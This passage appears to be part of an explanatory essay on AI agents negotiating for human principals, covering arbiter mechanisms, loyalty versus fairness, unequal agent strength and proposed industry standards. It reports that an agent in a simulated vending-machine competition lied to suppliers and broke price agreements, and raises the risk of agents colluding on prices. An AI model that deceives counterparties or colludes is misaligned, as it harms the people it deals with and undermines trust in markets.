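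Lying can also pay when a buyer does not know the seller's limit. Suppose the buyer's true limit is $1,000, and the seller's is equally likely to be anywhere from $800 to $1,000. If the seller is honest and the buyer reports a limit r dollars above $800, the buyer's expected gain is

r − 3r²/800.

An honest buyer reports $1,000, so r = 200 and the buyer's expected gain is $50. The buyer does best by reporting about $933, which raises its expected gain to $67 even though a third of the deals fall through. The seller's expected gain drops from $50 to $22, so their combined expected gain falls by about $11.

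Cognizant does not let the agents fill in the limits, partly so that they cannot be too kind to each other. A principal who understands the formula can still enter a false limit, and Cognizant acknowledges that the system has no safeguard against this. A buyer can also work out the seller's limit from the price. For example, a buyer who reported $1,000 and paid $955 can calculate that the seller's limit was 2 × 955 − 1,000 = $910, and can report $910 next time.

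An arbiter could remove the reason to lie by fixing the price before it sees either side's limit. But a fixed price of $955 would prevent a sale between a seller who needs at least $960 and a buyer who would pay up to $1,000. The designer has to choose between a price that responds to what people want and one they cannot manipulate.

### What an agent owes its principal

A principal might object to any of these attempts at fairness on the grounds that an agent's job is to get its principal the best deal, and that looking after the other side is the other agent's job. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe AI agents as systems that act "to achieve goals on behalf of human principals". Clubic notes that French law has regulated similar arrangements between people since 1804 and does not allow a representative to go beyond the task they were given. An AI agent is not a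 person in law, but a principal could still complain that it went beyond its task. If an agent could sell a trip for $995 and accepts $955 to be fair, it has given away $40 of its principal's money.

Fairness may still help the principal by making deals more likely, as the results for warm agents suggest. But, like the 2008 argument, this gives an agent a reason only to predict what others will accept, and it does not protect anyone who accepts bad terms. In Project Deal, Haiku agents kept making deals at worse prices, so the agents they dealt with had no reason to offer them more.

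Repeat business gives the principal a longer-term reason to be fair. Suppose an agent can squeeze an extra $20 out of a supplier, but the supplier will then refuse any further deals. If each future deal would have been worth $10 to the principal, taking the extra $20 is a mistake whenever the principal expects more than two of them. The argument is weaker if the supplier never discovers that it got a bad deal.

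Experiments with agents have hardly tested this reply. The negotiations in the MIT competition were single encounters, and Vaccaro and colleagues leave open whether the benefits of warmth grow when agents remember one another. Long relationships do not guarantee good conduct either. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* describes a simulated year of competition between vending machines in which the most profitable agent lied to suppliers and broke 11 price agreements with its rivals.

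A third reply is that the deal with the best price may not always be the best deal. One participant in Project Deal told Claude that, among coworkers, "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". An agent that haggled an extra $3 out of his colleagues would have served him badly. Another participant wanted his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", so an agent that was generous on his behalf would have gone against his wishes.

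This is the best argument for giving an agent fairness preferences, but it implies that those preferences should be the principal's, not the developer's. The agent therefore has to find out how much its principal would give up for a fairer deal, which a short interview may not reveal. Many people will not mention fairness, so the developer must still choose a default. The book exchange suggests that a cooperative default could lose the principal little when the stakes are low. When the sums are larger, the agent could ask its principal what to do.

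If a principal wants to be ruthless, an agent that follows the principal's values will not protect the other side. That protection requires limits the principal cannot switch off, such as a ban on lying. Such a ban is easier to reconcile with loyalty than a duty to share the gains equally, because the agent can still bargain as hard as its principal likes.

### When one side has the better agent

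Even if every agent is honest and loyal, the side with the stronger agent is likely to get better terms. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when it sold to another Opus agent. These averages cover different items, so the estimates for the same items are a better guide. Those estimates also show an advantage for the stronger agent.

The estimates also suggest that much of Opus's advantage comes at the other party's expense. Replacing Haiku with Opus as the seller's agent raises the price by $2.68, and doing the same for the buyer lowers it by $2.45, so replacing both raises it by only 23 cents. Stronger models did not obviously lead to more trade, either. The real market, where every agent was Opus, produced 186 of the 782 deals across all four markets, while the three simulated markets averaged about 199 each. The additional deals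 that Opus users made in the mixed markets may have replaced deals that Haiku users would have made.

If this is right, each person has a reason to pay for a stronger agent, although most of the benefit disappears once everyone has one. People who can't afford the upgrade lose money to those who can. According to Clubic, only subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro and Business Premium plans can use OpenAI's personal agents, which run on its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Meta charges for use of its Muse agents beyond a free allowance.

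Agents could also reduce inequality or increase it. According to Clubic, Vaccaro told the Financial Times that agents could help people who never had the time or money to hire a negotiator, but could widen existing gaps if wealthier people get the best agents first. Both could happen at once, since a tenant with a basic agent may do better than a tenant who bargains alone but still do worse than a landlord with an expensive agent.

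Fairness preferences are unlikely to solve this problem if they are optional. Someone who pays more for a stronger agent usually wants better terms, and has little reason to choose an agent that gives up that advantage. An arbiter like Cognizant's would help more, because it ignores how well each side argues. But a stronger agent could still be better at working out which false limit its principal should report. A marketplace could instead give both sides the same model, as Anthropic did in the real market, or tell people when the other side has a stronger one. Telling them would at least give the person with the weaker agent a reason to check the price before agreeing.

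### Standards for negotiating agents

Developers may make some of these choices for everyone. Anthropic is preparing negotiation standards for its agents, according to Clubic's account of a Financial Times report that relied on unnamed sources. The company has reportedly asked law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side. It wants to know when an agent should consult its principal during a negotiation, and how suspicious the agent should be of the other side's AI. It has also considered having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times.

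A signed document would answer part of the loyalty objection. If a principal has agreed in writing that the agent may turn down an extra $40 to keep a deal fair, the agent is not giving away money without permission. The document would do less for the other side, which has not signed it and may never see it. Lawyers, by comparison, serve one side but must follow professional rules that also protect the other, whatever the client wants.

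Unlike a single principal, a developer has a further reason to adopt such rules. When both sides use its agents, as in Anthropic's experiments, every dollar one customer gains by deception comes from another customer. This reason disappears when the other side uses a competitor's agent, and an agent that follows strict rules may then lose to one that does not. Shared rules would prevent this, but companies that agree on how their agents treat one another may be tempted to agree on prices too. France's competition authority reported in July that several companies feared collusion if agents negotiated prices among themselves. It also called for open standards so that no dominant company could set the market's rules alone.
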